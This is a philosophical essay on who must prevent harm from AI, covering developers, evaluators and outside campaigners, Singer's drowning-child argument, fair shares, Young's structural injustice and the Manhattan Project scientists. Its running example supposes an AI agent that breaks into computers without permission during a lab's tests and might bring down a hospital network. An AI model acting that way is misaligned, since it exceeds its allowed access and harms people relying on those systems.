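# Who must prevent harm from AI: the duties of developers, researchers and outside activists

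## What it means to be responsible for preventing a harm

Companies that build advanced AI systems impose risks on people who did not choose those risks and often do not know about them. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers disagree about who has to prevent the harm that may follow. The obvious candidate is the developer, or lab, which is the company that trains a model and decides whether to test, release or withdraw it. But the developer's engineers also make moral choices of their own, and it works with evaluators, the researchers, contractors and public institutes that test models for dangerous behaviour. Some of its critics are outsiders, who do not own the company, work for it or have any formal say in what it does. The hardest part of the question is whether an outsider can have a duty to prevent harm from a technology that somebody else makes.

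Suppose a lab develops an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of actions with software tools instead of only answering questions. In the lab's own tests, the agent sometimes breaks into computers without permission, but the lab publishes the results and releases it anyway. A campaigner who has never worked at the lab reads the results and concludes that the agent will eventually bring down a network, perhaps a hospital's. She cannot withdraw the agent, but she could write to a regulator, organise a protest or do nothing. The lab plainly owes the hospital something, but what the campaigner owes, if anything, depends partly on what "responsible" means.

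### Looking back and looking forward

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four senses of "A is responsible for O", adapted from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. A is a person, an institution or an AI system, and O is something that happens. A may have caused O, have a role whose tasks or duties concern O, be legally liable for O, or be morally responsible for O. Moral responsibility has two layers. O can be A's own doing, so that it is reasonable to ask A for reasons, and A can also deserve blame for it.

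The conditions for these senses build on each other. A is causally responsible if A is a necessary element in some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The lab's release, a user's instruction and the hospital's outdated software could all qualify. Moral authorship also requires that A could have chosen otherwise and could have foreseen the result. Blame requires, in addition, that A fell short of a duty or a standard of care. An AI system can cause things and perform tasks, but Porter and colleagues hold that it cannot have duties or deserve blame, because it cannot choose not to act as it does. An inquiry should therefore not end with the finding that an AI agent caused the harm.

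Forward-looking responsibility for a harm means having the task of seeing to it that the harm does not happen. Backward-looking responsibility, which includes legal liability, means being answerable for a harm that has happened, through blame, compensation or punishment. *Responsibility beyond Control* (van de Poel and Sand, 2023) takes its account of the forward-looking task from the political philosopher Robert Goodin. Someone with this task must satisfy herself that some process will prevent the harm, check from time to time that the process still works, and change it if it does not. She need not do the work herself. If she does all this properly, she has met her responsibility even if the harm occurs.

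Suppose the lab hires a new head of safety a month after releasing the agent. She had no part in building it or deciding to release it, so if it damaged a network in its first week, nobody can reasonably blame her. But from her first day, her job is to prevent the next incident. She has forward-looking responsibility without backward-looking responsibility. If she neglects that job and the agent damages a second network, she also has backward-looking responsibility for that damage.

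The two kinds of responsibility can also conflict. *Varieties of responsibility*, a paper on the duties of innovators, says that blame for product failures makes innovators less willing to learn about defects and to take on the task of preventing them. For example, an AI lab has a reason to publish fewer test results if it expects them to be used in lawsuits.

### Not harming, preventing harm, and being free to try

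The duty not to harm requires people not to cause harm or impose unjustified risk themselves. The duty to prevent harm also covers harm that someone else is causing. Porter and colleagues treat the duty not to harm as general, since everyone has a right not to be harmed, but say that people must come to the aid of others only "in some circumstances". Most of the dispute about outsiders is over what those circumstances are.

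The lab in the example has both a duty not to harm and a duty to prevent harm. They overlap because the lab can avoid imposing an unjustified risk on the hospital only through preventive work, such as testing, restricting or withdrawing the agent. The campaigner can meet the duty not to harm by doing nothing. If she owes the hospital anything more, it must be under a duty to prevent harm, which needs a separate argument.

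A weaker possibility is that the campaigner may act but need not, in which case nobody can blame her for not acting. Van de Poel and Sand defend something close to this. Greta Thunberg, Nelson Mandela and Martin Luther King took on responsibility for evils that they did not at first control, although philosophers commonly assume that nobody can be responsible for what lies beyond their control. Van de Poel and Sand argue that in such cases people take responsibility first and then try to gain the control it calls for. They hold that this can be permissible and reasonable, though it is often supererogatory, meaning praiseworthy but not required.

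The examples favor the theory because most readers now approve of those three causes. A campaigner who is wrong about the danger can take on responsibility just as sincerely, and van de Poel and Sand ask whether a person can assume too much responsibility. Being permitted to take up a cause also doesn't settle which methods are acceptable.

If the campaigner does have a duty, it must be one she can fulfil. Porter and colleagues say that a fair role must be achievable for the person who holds it, and the same limit seems right here. She may be able to make sure that the regulator has read the test results, but she cannot make sure that the agent harms nobody.

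### Six grounds for a preventive duty

There must be a reason why a duty to prevent harm falls on one party and not another. Political philosophers have studied this mainly in relation to poverty and the duties of states. Collins (2016), in *Distributing states' duties*, lists six connections that can single someone out: a merely causal contribution to the victim's situation, a contribution through one's own agency (perhaps without fault), blame for the situation, a special capacity to remedy it, benefit from it, and a shared community with the victim. David Miller uses the same six factors in his theory of responsibility for remedying deprivation. Dzah, in a thesis on Miller, reports that Miller weighs them equally and considers them together.

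The list needs some adapting for AI, because the harm lies mostly in the future. Nobody is to blame for the outcome yet, while knowledge and professional role matter a good deal. Arguments about AI rely mostly on six grounds: creation of the risk, control, knowledge, benefit, an accepted role, and the ability to help without much sacrifice.

Responsibility for creating the risk falls on the developer and on the employees who built the system or approved its release. An engineer who wrote one component may have contributed little, but she is still a cause. Whether she also shares in the company's wrong is a question of complicity, which is responsibility for knowingly contributing to someone else's wrong. Evaluators do not create a risk by measuring it, unless they lose control of a test, and campaigners do not create the risk either.

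The developer again has the most control, and within it the executives who can stop a release have more than the staff who can only object. Evaluators control their own tests and reports, and outsiders by definition have no formal control. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) accept that developers cannot predict everything a trained model will do, and so control it less than other programmers control their software. They argue that this does not excuse developers, who still control their precautions and their compliance with the rules. In their view, developers appear to have a prima facie responsibility (one that stands unless something defeats it) to manage the risks of their systems. Holding a developer responsible must encourage better conduct. It must also be fair, which depends on whether the developer could know of the risk and decide whether to accept it, and the lab in the example did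 both.

The developer and its safety staff usually know the most about a potential harm, evaluators may know as much about the behaviour they test, and outsiders know what has become public. Knowledge alone does not seem to create a duty, since a person who foresees a harm and can do nothing about it owes nothing, but it matters a lot when combined with the power to prevent the harm. A lab also cannot escape responsibility by declining to test. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, in *Designing Responsibility* (2017), accepts ignorance as an excuse only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent.

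The developer and its investors benefit from the risk, as do employees, through pay and shares, and evaluators who depend on contracts from labs. Every customer benefits too, so benefit is the least selective ground for responsibility. Taken alone, it would give millions of monthly subscribers a duty to prevent harm.

For people who did not create the danger, the strongest ground for responsibility is probably a role they have accepted. This applies to evaluators and to a lab's safety engineers. An evaluator who sees the agent break into a computer and leaves it out of her report has failed at her job, but a passer-by who noticed the same thing and said nothing has not. Roles can be unfair, however. Porter and colleagues object to asking an engineer to deliver on time when that conflicts with her duty to make the product acceptably safe. Campaigners start with no such role but can acquire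 one. If the campaigner founds a watchdog and promises to monitor the lab, others may rely on her and stop watching, and she may then owe them work that was optional before.

Being able to help prevent a harm without much sacrifice can make someone responsible for doing so, even an outsider who had no part in the technology. This applies more strongly to the developer, since the lab can withdraw the agent by its own decision. A campaigner's easy options, such as writing a letter, are unlikely to work, and the options that might force the lab to act could require a great sacrifice from her. A separate dispute about fair shares concerns how much she must do when others who could help do nothing.

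The developer satisfies all six grounds. Employees satisfy several, evaluators mainly knowledge and role, and the campaigner knowledge and perhaps the ability to help. If the grounds are weighted equally, she is last in line to act, but that does not show that she has no duty. Erck's *Taking responsibility responsibly* describes the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's view that structural injustice obliges people to work with others toward institutional change. On that view, the campaigner would have a duty to join a common effort, but would not be expected to stop the lab by herself. The view fits this case imperfectly because Young was writing about injustice embedded in social structures, whereas the release of the agent was one company's decision.

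### Who decides, who gains and who bears the risk

Every risk involves someone who decides on it, someone who gains from it and someone who is exposed to it. Douglas and colleagues apply these three roles to AI, using the philosopher Jonathan Wolff's account of how they can combine. When a company decides and its customers both benefit and bear the risk, the relation is paternalistic. When a regulator decides how others share the gains and dangers, the relation is adjudicatory. A company can also take on a risk for its users, as Microsoft did when it promised to pay the legal costs of customers whose work with its AI tools infringed copyright. The most ethically troubling combination is the negative externality, where one party decides and gains while another bears the risk, so the party deciding has less reason to be careful.

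Douglas and colleagues give the example of a robotaxi company in a suburb. Passengers depend on the company's decisions but have chosen to ride. Pedestrians and other drivers have made no such choice, and within the limits of traffic law the company can decide as it likes how much risk they face. Douglas and colleagues call this domination, meaning arbitrary power over others, and they see the company's duties to reduce the risk and answer for it as a way of limiting that power. They mention in passing that the one thing the other road users can do is campaign for a ban.

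The campaigner in the opening case may use the same hospital as everybody else in her town, and so be exposed to the risk she criticizes. That exposure gives her a claim against the lab, but it does not by itself give her a duty to anyone. A pedestrian who never protests against robotaxis, for example, has wronged nobody. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, describe the claim using the political scientist Mark Bovens's idea of a forum, a body that can judge an actor and to which the actor must explain itself. They allow the forum to include both the injured and people who speak for them, such as advocacy groups and journalists. An outsider can therefore be entitled to demand answers even if she has no duty to do so.

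### The problem of many hands

A developer consists of hundreds or thousands of people. Thompson (1980) described the difficulty this creates in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. The usual answers assign responsibility through the hierarchy or to the whole group, and he thought both distort the idea of responsibility. He proposed asking whether each person's acts or omissions were a cause of the outcome, and whether she acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

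In his later work Thompson rejects a common excuse, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If it clears one person, it clears all the others too, and nobody is responsible. Van de Poel and Sand borrow a case with the same structure from Gunnar Björnsson. Three people, unaware of each other, each pour a substance into a lake, and two portions are enough to poison it. The lake would still have been poisoned if any one of them had held back, yet most people would hold all three responsible. A lab that says a rival would have released the same agent a month later is making the excuse Thompson rejects, and it doesn't escape blame that way. The rival still matters to the forward-looking question of what the lab should do, because holding back may prevent little if the rival goes ahead.

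Helen Nissenbaum brought the problem to computing in 1996, and Cooper and colleagues, with Nissenbaum among them, later revised her analysis for machine learning. She had found many hands at four levels:

- Companies produce software in settings where no one person is responsible for every development decision.
- Separate groups of engineers write separate parts, often on top of code from elsewhere.
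- Finished programs interact with other programs that may be unreliable.
- Hardware contributes to what the whole system does, so a fault may lie in the code, the machine or the connection between them.

Machine learning increases the number of people involved in making and running a system. One group defines the task and assembles the data, another chooses and trains the model, others select the version that scores best, and another monitors it in use. A bias in the data can grow at later stages. Many companies also start from a model trained by another company, which many people helped to build. If such a model does harm in a use that its maker neither recommended nor ruled out, the maker may be partly to blame. Cooper and colleagues consider tracing these harms technically difficult but possible.

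The division of labour also affects what people think their job is. In *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020) observe that engineers may focus on the quality and safety of one product while managers focus on revenue, each expecting somebody else to consider the wider effects. Ethicists brought in to consider those effects may have only an advisory role, "without real say".

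Two failures can result. In what Braham and van Hees call a responsibility void, people's combined actions produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible. In what they call fragmented responsibility, different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. (A related idea, the responsibility gap, is a supposed case in which a machine causes harm and no human meets the conditions for blame.) Fragmentation looks more common than a true void, and it makes scapegoating easier. After an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, only the safety driver was held criminally liable. Porter and colleagues agree that she was negligent, but they point to well-documented engineering failures behind the crash, for which prosecutors did not charge the company.

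Thompson proposes that an organisation or the state assign responsibility before anything goes wrong, by naming particular people to monitor how the organisation works and to change it or recommend changes. If they neglect the task, everyone then knows whom to blame. These overseers must be both independent and knowledgeable, but Thompson concedes that the two requirements conflict, because detailed knowledge of an organisation comes largely from working inside it. A lab's engineers know the agent best but depend on the lab for their salaries, while the campaigner, who is independent of the lab, knows only what it has published.

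## A child pushed into a pond, and what the bystander owes

The best-known argument that people must prevent harm they did not cause comes from the moral philosopher Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). Singer imagines walking past a shallow pond and seeing a child drowning. He ought to wade in, because muddy clothes matter very little compared with a death. He argues that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. He was writing about the refugees of East Bengal, at least nine million people without enough food or shelter, and meant the principle to cover them as well as the child.

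He also offers a weaker version, on which we must prevent something very bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Under the strong version, a rich person must keep giving until another gift would cause her and her dependants as much suffering as it relieved, while under the weak one she may stop once she would have to sacrifice something that matters morally. The weak version is enough to require the passer-by at the pond to help, because she has only her clothes to lose.

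In both versions, the duty does not depend on how far away the victim is or how many other people could help. Singer asks whether he would have less of a duty if other people stood just as close to the pond, had also noticed the child and were doing nothing. He thinks the answer is obviously no. But he doesn't say how the child got into the water, and the case reads most naturally as an accident.

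### Who goes in first

Suppose instead that a man pushed the child in and is still standing at the edge, next to a bystander who saw it happen. Either of them could pull the child out and suffer nothing worse than wet clothes.

The man who pushed the child in has every reason to act that the bystander has, since he can see her and can easily save her. Unlike the bystander, he has also broken his duty not to harm her, and by pulling her out he can still keep the assault from becoming a killing. He can hardly complain if the burden of the rescue falls on him, because he made it necessary. If the water were deep and cold, we might excuse the bystander for staying on the bank and still expect the man to take the risk.

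So his duty comes first, and if he is already wading in, the bystander can stay dry. But it doesn't follow that the rescue is his job and not hers. That inference repeats a mistake Singer found in a common argument about charity. The argument's premises are that if everyone in comfortable circumstances gave £5, the refugees would have enough, and that nobody has reason to give more than other people in the same position. Its conclusion is that nobody has to give more than £5. Singer accepts both premises, but points out that the conclusion holds only if everyone else does give £5, and they won't. Similarly, the bystander has nothing to do if the man rescues the child, but this doesn't settle what she should do if he doesn't.

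The bystander's duty depended on the child's need and on how easily she could meet it, and the push changed neither. Stemplowska (2019), in *Coercing Compliers to Do More Than One's Fair Share*, says that no decent person thinks strangers could owe help to children whose parents died of natural causes but not to children whose parents were murdered. Kugelberg and Stemplowska, in *Partial Compliance Theory*, describe a similar case in which somebody uses a rabid dog to infect five people, and five others catch rabies from a dog they run into by chance. The first five have been wronged as well as injured, but all ten should have an equal chance of timely treatment.

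The man therefore has the primary duty, and the bystander has a fallback duty, which takes effect when he refuses or will clearly be too late. He still owes the rescue even while she is carrying it out. If they both stand and watch, they both wrong the child. He has done something far worse, but that does not reduce her blame. Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, argues that there is no upper limit to the wrongdoing a single emergency can produce, as long as everyone who ignores it had a duty to help.

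How long the bystander may wait for the man who pushed the child to act depends on how soon the harm will come. At the pond she has a few seconds, but if the danger were months away, she would have time to argue with him first.

### Ten people who owe ten each

The case of the pushed child raises two questions that philosophers usually treat separately. One is what a wrongdoer must repair, which Stemplowska assigns to corrective justice. The other is how people who did not cause a problem should divide the work of solving it. A person's fair share is the part they would have to do if everyone who owed a part did theirs. Taking up the slack means doing more than one's fair share because others have done less than theirs.

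Suppose that averting a harm costs 100 and that ten people can contribute equally easily, so each owes 10. Five of them refuse. If the other five pay 10 each, they raise 50. What that achieves depends on the harm. If ten patients each need medicine that costs 10, five of them get it. If the money is for a flood wall, 50 buys half a wall and the town floods anyway. The question is whether the five must pay 20 each, which would avert the whole harm in both cases.

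The legal and political philosopher Liam Murphy says no. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), he defends the compliance condition, which a review of the book describes as the view that morality should not ask more of someone who does her part than it would if everyone did theirs. Each of us separately owes it to everyone else not to harm them, but Murphy thinks the duty to help belongs first to the whole group of people able to help, and each member owes a fair share of it. Five people who walk away fail to do their share but don't increase anyone else's, so the remaining five still owe 10, though they may pay 20 if they like.

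David Miller, whose six factors for remedying deprivation appeared earlier, reaches a similar result with a different argument. In *Taking up the slack*, Miller (2013) asks what justice requires of the others when some people could have done their fair share of averting a harm but chose not to. According to Kugelberg and Stemplowska, his main reason for protecting the others is that if five people walk away from the pond, they remain responsible for what they failed to do, so it would be wrong to shift the burden onto those who stayed. If a fallen tree had instead stopped the five from reaching the pond, nobody would be responsible for their absence.

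In a later article, *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, Miller illustrates this with a borrowed car. Ben and Charles borrow it from Mary and promise to return it in perfect condition, but they accidentally damage it. Each owes half the cost of the repair. If Ben refuses to pay, Charles has a reason to cover Ben's half, since Mary was generous and should not lose money because of it, but Miller denies that Charles has to. The example is persuasive partly because Mary loses only money. It would be much less persuasive if she needed the car to get to hospital that night.

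Miller answers such cases by distinguishing duties of justice, which the victim can claim as a right and which others may enforce, from humanitarian duties. A person who has done her share may have a humanitarian duty to do more. Miller is therefore closer to his critics than he first appears, since they would mostly agree that a decent person pays the second 10 to save a life. They disagree over whether anyone may force her to pay it.

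Neither Murphy nor Miller says how the victims should feel about the missing 50. *fair shares and others responsibilities* (2008), a short philosophical blog post, argues that if it is unfair for people who did their part to suffer for other people's failings, it is also unfair for the needy to suffer for them, and the needy have much more to lose. Capping the contributors at 10 means that the victims bear the missing 50.

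Stemplowska attacks the idea of a fixed share more directly. A share has to be calculated at some moment, and she thinks no moment will do. People arrive at a pond one after another, perhaps twenty seconds apart, so any choice of when to count them is arbitrary. Counting from a time when everyone was still doing what they should doesn't work either, because many emergencies exist only because somebody did wrong. Before the child was pushed, for example, there was no rescue to share. The natural alternative is to recalculate whenever the facts change. If ten adults stand by a pond with ten drowning children, each owes one rescue, but if five adults leave, each remaining adult owes two.

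Stemplowska has another argument, which she credits to Victor Tadros. In it, one adult saves all ten children without noticeable hardship. If each adult's share were fixed, the other nine would each still have a duty to save a child, even though no children are left in the water. Someone might reply that the duty lapses because nobody can carry it out any more. Stemplowska answers that anyone who says this has conceded her point, because each person's duty then depends on what remains to be done.

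A defender of Murphy might answthat the compliance condition only caps how much a duty can grow when others don't do their part, and that the duty can still shrink when others do more. The example counts against fixed shares, but much less against a cap.

A cap on what each person owes is harder to defend when doing more would require only a trivial sacrifice. In *Fairness and Fair Shares*, Horton (2011) describes two passers-by, Jane and John, who come upon two drowning children. Each should save one, but John refuses, and Jane could save both with a small additional sacrifice. Horton reads Murphy as accepting that Jane does not have to save the second child, which almost nobody finds believable. Stemplowska cites the same pages of Murphy's book for the milder claim that one-off rescues may call for a different response. Even on her reading, the compliance condition covers recurring emergencies.

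Horton thinks fairness still matters. In his view, the burdens of a common task should fall on everyone who ought to contribute, and it is unfair to ask the willing to do the unwilling's share as well. But unfairness comes in degrees, and in Jane's case it is slight enough that a life easily outweighs it. In the example with ten people, the objection to contributing 20 is stronger than Jane's, and it would be much stronger if nine people defaulted and the last one faced the whole 100. Horton allows that the objection could then be decisive even if the benefit to others was still large. He gives no figure for the point at which it becomes decisive, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

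Finley argues that the five who default commit two wrongs, one against the people they fail to help and one against the contributors, who have to work harder because of them. The contributors therefore do have a complaint, but it is against the defaulters. Finley follows the philosopher Anja Karnein here, who defends a duty to take up the slack on similar lines. The unfairness counts towards compensation afterwards, but it does not reduce what the victims can ask for now. This seems the best answer to Miller, because it keeps responsibility with the defaulters, as he wants, without reducing the help owed to the victims.

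One remaining worry comes from L. Jonathan Cohen, an early defender of fair shares. He feared that if people knew others had a duty to take up the slack, some would be tempted to do less than their share and count on more conscientious people to cover for them. Finley replies that what we can demand of people differs from what we can predict they will do, so someone who doesn't do his share still owes it, even if everyone knows that others will step in. This answers the moral excuse for holding back but, as Finley admits, does nothing about the temptation.

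Stemplowska holds that solving the problem takes priority over dividing the burden fairly, and that people should then divide it as fairly as an effective solution allows. She limits this priority to cases of dire need. A university department may have a shared duty to mark exams, and parents at a primary school may owe it to the school to tidy up after an event, but she doubts that those who do their share must also do the rest when others go home. She gives no argument for this limit, though it fits the idea that the victim's need creates the extra duty.

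Climate change is a real case in which other people caused much of the harm. Hohl and Roser (2011), in *Stepping in for the Polluters*, ask whether countries that are willing to do their part should also try to make up for those that are not. They find a pro tanto reason to do so (a reason that counts but that others can outweigh), because dangerous climate change violates human rights. They grant that the duty is unfair, but defend it against that objection and against the objection that it would not work. Schwenkenbecher, in *Bridging The Emissions Gap*, similarly argues that capable states should cut emissions more than they would have to if every state complied. However, most capable states have emitted a good deal themselves, so few of them resemble the bystander at the pond, and some of the cuts that seem to make up for other states may be ones they owe for their own emissions.

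### Who may claim repayment

If the contributors must pay first and seek repayment later, it matters who owes them. Suppose again that five of the ten pay 20 each and avert the harm, but that one of the ten culpably created the danger. The table is based on the assumption that he should bear the whole cost if he can, and that the others should share equally whatever he cannot pay.

| Situation | Final fair share of each innocent person | Who repays the contributors |
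|---|---|---|
| Nobody among the ten created the danger | 10 | Each of the five defaulters pays 10, so each contributor gets 10 back |
| One defaulter created it and can pay | 0 | He pays 100, so each contributor gets 20 back |
| One defaulter created it and has no money | 11.11 | The other four defaulters pay 11.11 each, so each contributor gets 8.89 back |
| One contributor created it and can pay | 0 | He pays 80 to the other four contributors, who get 20 each |

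In the last row, the creator still owes money after joining in the rescue. He has paid 20 like everyone else, but he owed the full amount, and he has no claim on the five who stayed away. In the third row, the innocent contributors bear a cost that was never theirs, although they keep a claim against him in case he ever has money. Equal shares do not solve the harder problem of how to divide the cost when several people created a danger to different degrees.

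Stemplowska supports the idea of repayment with a case about refugees. A state she calls Slacker takes in very few and forces Fair, a state that has already taken its share, to accept more. Fair must not resist if resisting would leave the refugees without protection, but it can still claim compensation from Slacker, both for the extra work and for the coercion. On this view, the bystander's claim to repayment is no reason to delay rescuing the child from the pond.

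Defaulters may deny that they owe anything. Finley imagines six drowning children and three equally strong swimmers, each of whom can save two easily and three at most. One swimmer saves two, sees that the other swimmers, Smith and Jones, are doing nothing, and saves a third before it is too late for the rest. Jones then argues that because Smith was never going to help, the first swimmer would have had to save three even if she had joined in, so she added nothing to his burden. Smith can say the same about Jones. Their argument is close to an excuse Dennis Thompson rejected, that somebody else would have done it. Finley answers that both contributed to the extra burden, because each culpably failed to respond to the children's need and the two failures together were enough to impose it.

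### Harm without a culprit

In the pond case, a man pushed the child in. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young was interested in harms where no such person can be found. Her example, as Kugelberg and Stemplowska retell it, is Sandy, a single mother whose building a developer buys.

The only flat she can find is far from her work, so she buys a car. She then cannot afford the three-month deposit that landlords typically ask for. She may end up homeless, although everyone she dealt with acted permissibly and several people went out of their way to help her.

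In *Responsibility for Justice*, published in 2011 after her death, Young contrasts two ways of assigning responsibility for such outcomes. Under the liability model, the person whose wrongful act caused the harm is responsible, and Young would keep this model for cases like the man at the pond. For structural injustice she proposes a social connection model, under which everyone whose ordinary actions help sustain the unjust process shares a responsibility to change it, without being to blame for it. They can meet that responsibility only by acting together.

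So many people qualify that Young needs a way to decide who should do what. She suggests four considerations, using the global clothing industry as her example. The first is power, or the ability to influence the process, which a large retailer has more of than a single seamstress. The second is privilege. People who benefit from the arrangement, such as comfortable shoppers, can change their habits without serious hardship. The third is interest in change. Young includes the exploited workers here, because they know their own situation best and have the most reason to see that reform succeeds. The fourth is collective ability. People who already belong to a group that can act, such as a trade union, a church or a student association, can start sooner than scattered individuals.

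These considerations help people decide what kind of thing to do more than how much to do. Young does not rank them, and they can conflict. For example, a retailer may have great power but also a strong interest in leaving things as they are. The considerations also yield no figure like the 10 or the 20 in the example above, so they cannot settle whether a union that has campaigned for ten years may stop because the shoppers never joined in.

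Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's book, objected to separating responsibility from blame. Suppose a person has a responsibility to help change an unjust practice and does nothing for a year. Young would have us ask her what she can do now, but Nussbaum thinks we should also blame her for the year of inaction. Otherwise she could neglect the task indefinitely without ever being blamed, and people who did wrong in the past would escape blame too.

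Young had a practical reason for her view. She thought that blame makes people defensive and sets them arguing about whose fault it is, when the task needs their cooperation. That may be good advice for campaigners, but it seems incomplete as an account of responsibility, because a task that nobody can be blamed for neglecting is hard to distinguish from a suggestion. Forward-looking responsibility becomes backward-looking when someone neglects it, and Nussbaum is asking Young to accept that. Kugelberg and Stemplowska also doubt that Sandy's case is as free of wrongdoing as it looks. Someone further from the scene may be to blame, since the local government may have failed to provide affordable housing or decent public transport, or national officials may have failed to build a fairer economy.

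### Strangers with nobody in charge

Young's model depends on people acting together, but a crowd of strangers has no way of making decisions together. Virginia Held's 1970 paper *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* addresses this problem. In one of her cases, strangers in a subway car watch one man attack another. Together they could restrain the attacker without much danger to themselves. Held argues that when the right action is obvious to any reasonable person, the passengers can be responsible as a collection for failing to take it.

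In another case, several passers-by find a man trapped in a collapsed building. There are several ways to get him out, but they disagree about which to try, and he dies while they argue. The first duty of strangers in this position is to organise themselves into a group that can choose a plan. Held holds the passers-by responsible for failing to do this, but not for failing to carry out a particular plan, because none was obviously right.

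Stephanie Collins has challenged part of this. *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* reports her argument that a set of bystanders cannot bear a duty until it has a procedure for making decisions, though its members do have a duty to "collectivize", meaning to form a group with such a procedure. Miller thinks this second duty undermines her objection, because it is hard to see why strangers should have to form a group unless they already had a rescue to carry out. He holds that the duty to rescue falls on all of them together from the start, and that they must then divide it fairly. Sometimes they can do this almost without speaking, as in his example of two people who each pick up an oar while a third launches the boat.

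It may not matter much to the individual who is right, since Held, Collins and Miller would all have her speak up. They disagree about what she owes if nobody listens. In Miller's example, Alice tries to get the people on a beach to agree on who should rescue a bather and signals that she will go if they choose her, but the others are indifferent or obstinate. Miller says that Alice now has a strong moral reason to save the bather, and perhaps a humanitarian duty, but not a duty of justice. This is strange, because Miller would say that the bather had a right to Alice's help if she had been the only one there, and it is not clear why the arrival of people who won't help should take that right away.

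### When only the owner can stop it

So far every bystander could have carried out at least part of the rescue herself. Now suppose that a landowner opens a sluice above the pond and the water starts to rise around a child stranded on a rock. The controls are in a locked shed, the landowner has the only key, and the current is too strong for anyone to wade across. An argument from ownership says that the bystander is off the hook:

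1. Only the owner can close the sluice.
2. Nobody has a duty to do what she cannot do.
3. So the bystander has no duty to close the sluice.
4. So the bystander has no duty to protect the child.

The third step follows from the first two. The fourth follows only if closing the sluice is the one thing that could help, and it rarely is. If the landowner doesn't know that a child is in the way, a shout might be enough. If he does know, the bystander can argue with him, call the fire brigade, or run to the road and fetch people with a rope. She can't close the sluice herself, but she can still meet her duty by warning the landowner, pressing him to act, or organising others to help.

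Finley's account of rescue explains why the content should vary in this way. What each person must do depends on her abilities, the size of the need, the burden she can reasonably bear and how much others will do. In one of his cases, three children are drowning, and a strong swimmer who could easily save two saves none. A weaker swimmer saves two with tremendous effort, and the third child dies. The weaker swimmer has not wronged that child, because she could not have done more. The same is true of the bystander at the sluice if she shouts, telephones and fetches help, and the child still drowns. She can meet her duty without preventing the harm, as in Goodin's account of forward-looking responsibility.

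Another of Finley's cases is closer to the position of someone who can help only if another person cooperates. A poisoned man needs an antidote made of two ingredients, each useless alone. Jones has one and Smith has the other. Jones rushes over with hers and begs Smith for his, but Smith refuses because he likes its colour, and the man dies. Smith is responsible for the death and Jones is not. If neither had been willing to help, Finley thinks both would have been responsible, although neither could have saved the man alone. So Jones had to offer her ingredient and plead with Smith, even though she could not change the outcome by herself.

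The comparison is limited because an outsider may have only her arguments to contribute. Jones held half of the antidote, so the man would have lived if Smith had agreed. An owner who has already rejected an outsider's arguments may not change his mind on hearing them again. Kugelberg and Stemplowska set aside cases in which one person's compliance makes no difference to the outcome, so most of the dispute about slack offers little help here. A duty to press an owner seems to weaken as the chance of persuading him falls. That is one reason to organise, since forty neighbours at the gate may be more likely to persuade him than one.

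Miller would allow more than pleading. He imagines being unable to swim and sharing a beach with a strong swimmer who watches complacently while a bather struggles. He thinks he would be allowed to threaten to throw the swimmer's expensive camera into the sea, though he does not say he would have to. But if a threat or a shout requires little sacrifice and might well save a life, Singer's principle would make it a duty. This reasoning stops holding as the methods become riskier for the person using them or more harmful to others.

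"Cannot" can also mean "is not permitted to". Suppose the bystander has bolt cutters in her car. She is able to close the sluice, but the landowner has a right to keep people out of his shed. The principle that nobody must do the impossible does not apply here. The question is whether the child's life outweighs a broken lock. It plainly does when the danger is certain and immediate, but the judgment is much less obvious when the danger is distant or disputed. Whether the law should excuse her is a separate matter.

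Distance may also affect whether the bystander has a duty at all. Singer gives it no moral weight, but Miller thinks the duty of rescue arises from a direct encounter, in which the victim usually depends on this particular rescuer, the two face each other as human beings, and the emergency falls within the space for which the rescuer takes some responsibility. Outside such encounters, the bystander still has a reason to help, but Miller thinks that calling it an obligation could severely limit her freedom, because there would be no end to the people she might have to save. So if the sluice threatened a village fifty miles downstream, Singer would say that the bystander must try to stop the landowner, while Miller might say only that she has good reason to.

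Murphy's cap still leaves room for some duties here. On the fair share view, as Kugelberg and Stemplowska describe it, other people's failures may require someone to act in new ways, provided that the burden on her stays within her share. Writing to the landowner or spending an evening at a village meeting could easily be a smaller burden than that. Someone who accepts the compliance condition can therefore still owe a modest effort to warn people and press for action, but she can refuse to give up her job and campaign full time to make up for the villagers who did nothing.

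Singer noticed that many people who said famine relief was the government's responsibility used this as a reason not to give, and then did nothing to make the government act. He wanted them to campaign as well as give, and said he would sympathise with anyone who thought campaigning was more important. Campaigning also has an advantage over stepping in because, if it succeeds, the person who created the danger bears the cost of removing it. If the bystander and her neighbours build a wall around the village instead of persuading the landowner to close his sluice, they do his share for him and must try to get their money back.

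## Scientists of the atomic bomb project, 1944 to 1945

Unlike the bystander at the sluice, the scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, helped create the danger. But the weapon they made belonged to the United States government, and they had no authority over whether to drop it. By the end of 1944 many of them had lost their main reason for making it, the fear that Nazi Germany would have one first. Joseph Rotblat left the project. James Franck and six colleagues wrote a report against a surprise attack on Japan, and Leo Szilard organised a petition to the president.

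### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Rotblat was a Polish physicist who came with a British team to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb. He had joined the project because he thought only the threat of retaliation could stop Germany from using such a weapon. The blogger Bruce Miller (2005) quotes Rotblat as saying he never meant anyone to use the bomb, even against the Germans.

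Rotblat (1985), in *Leaving the bomb project*, recalled General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was writing forty years later and did not vouch for the exact words. The remark shocked him because the Soviet Union was an ally and thousands of its people were dying every day on the Eastern Front. When it became evident late in 1944 that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, he asked permission to go home.

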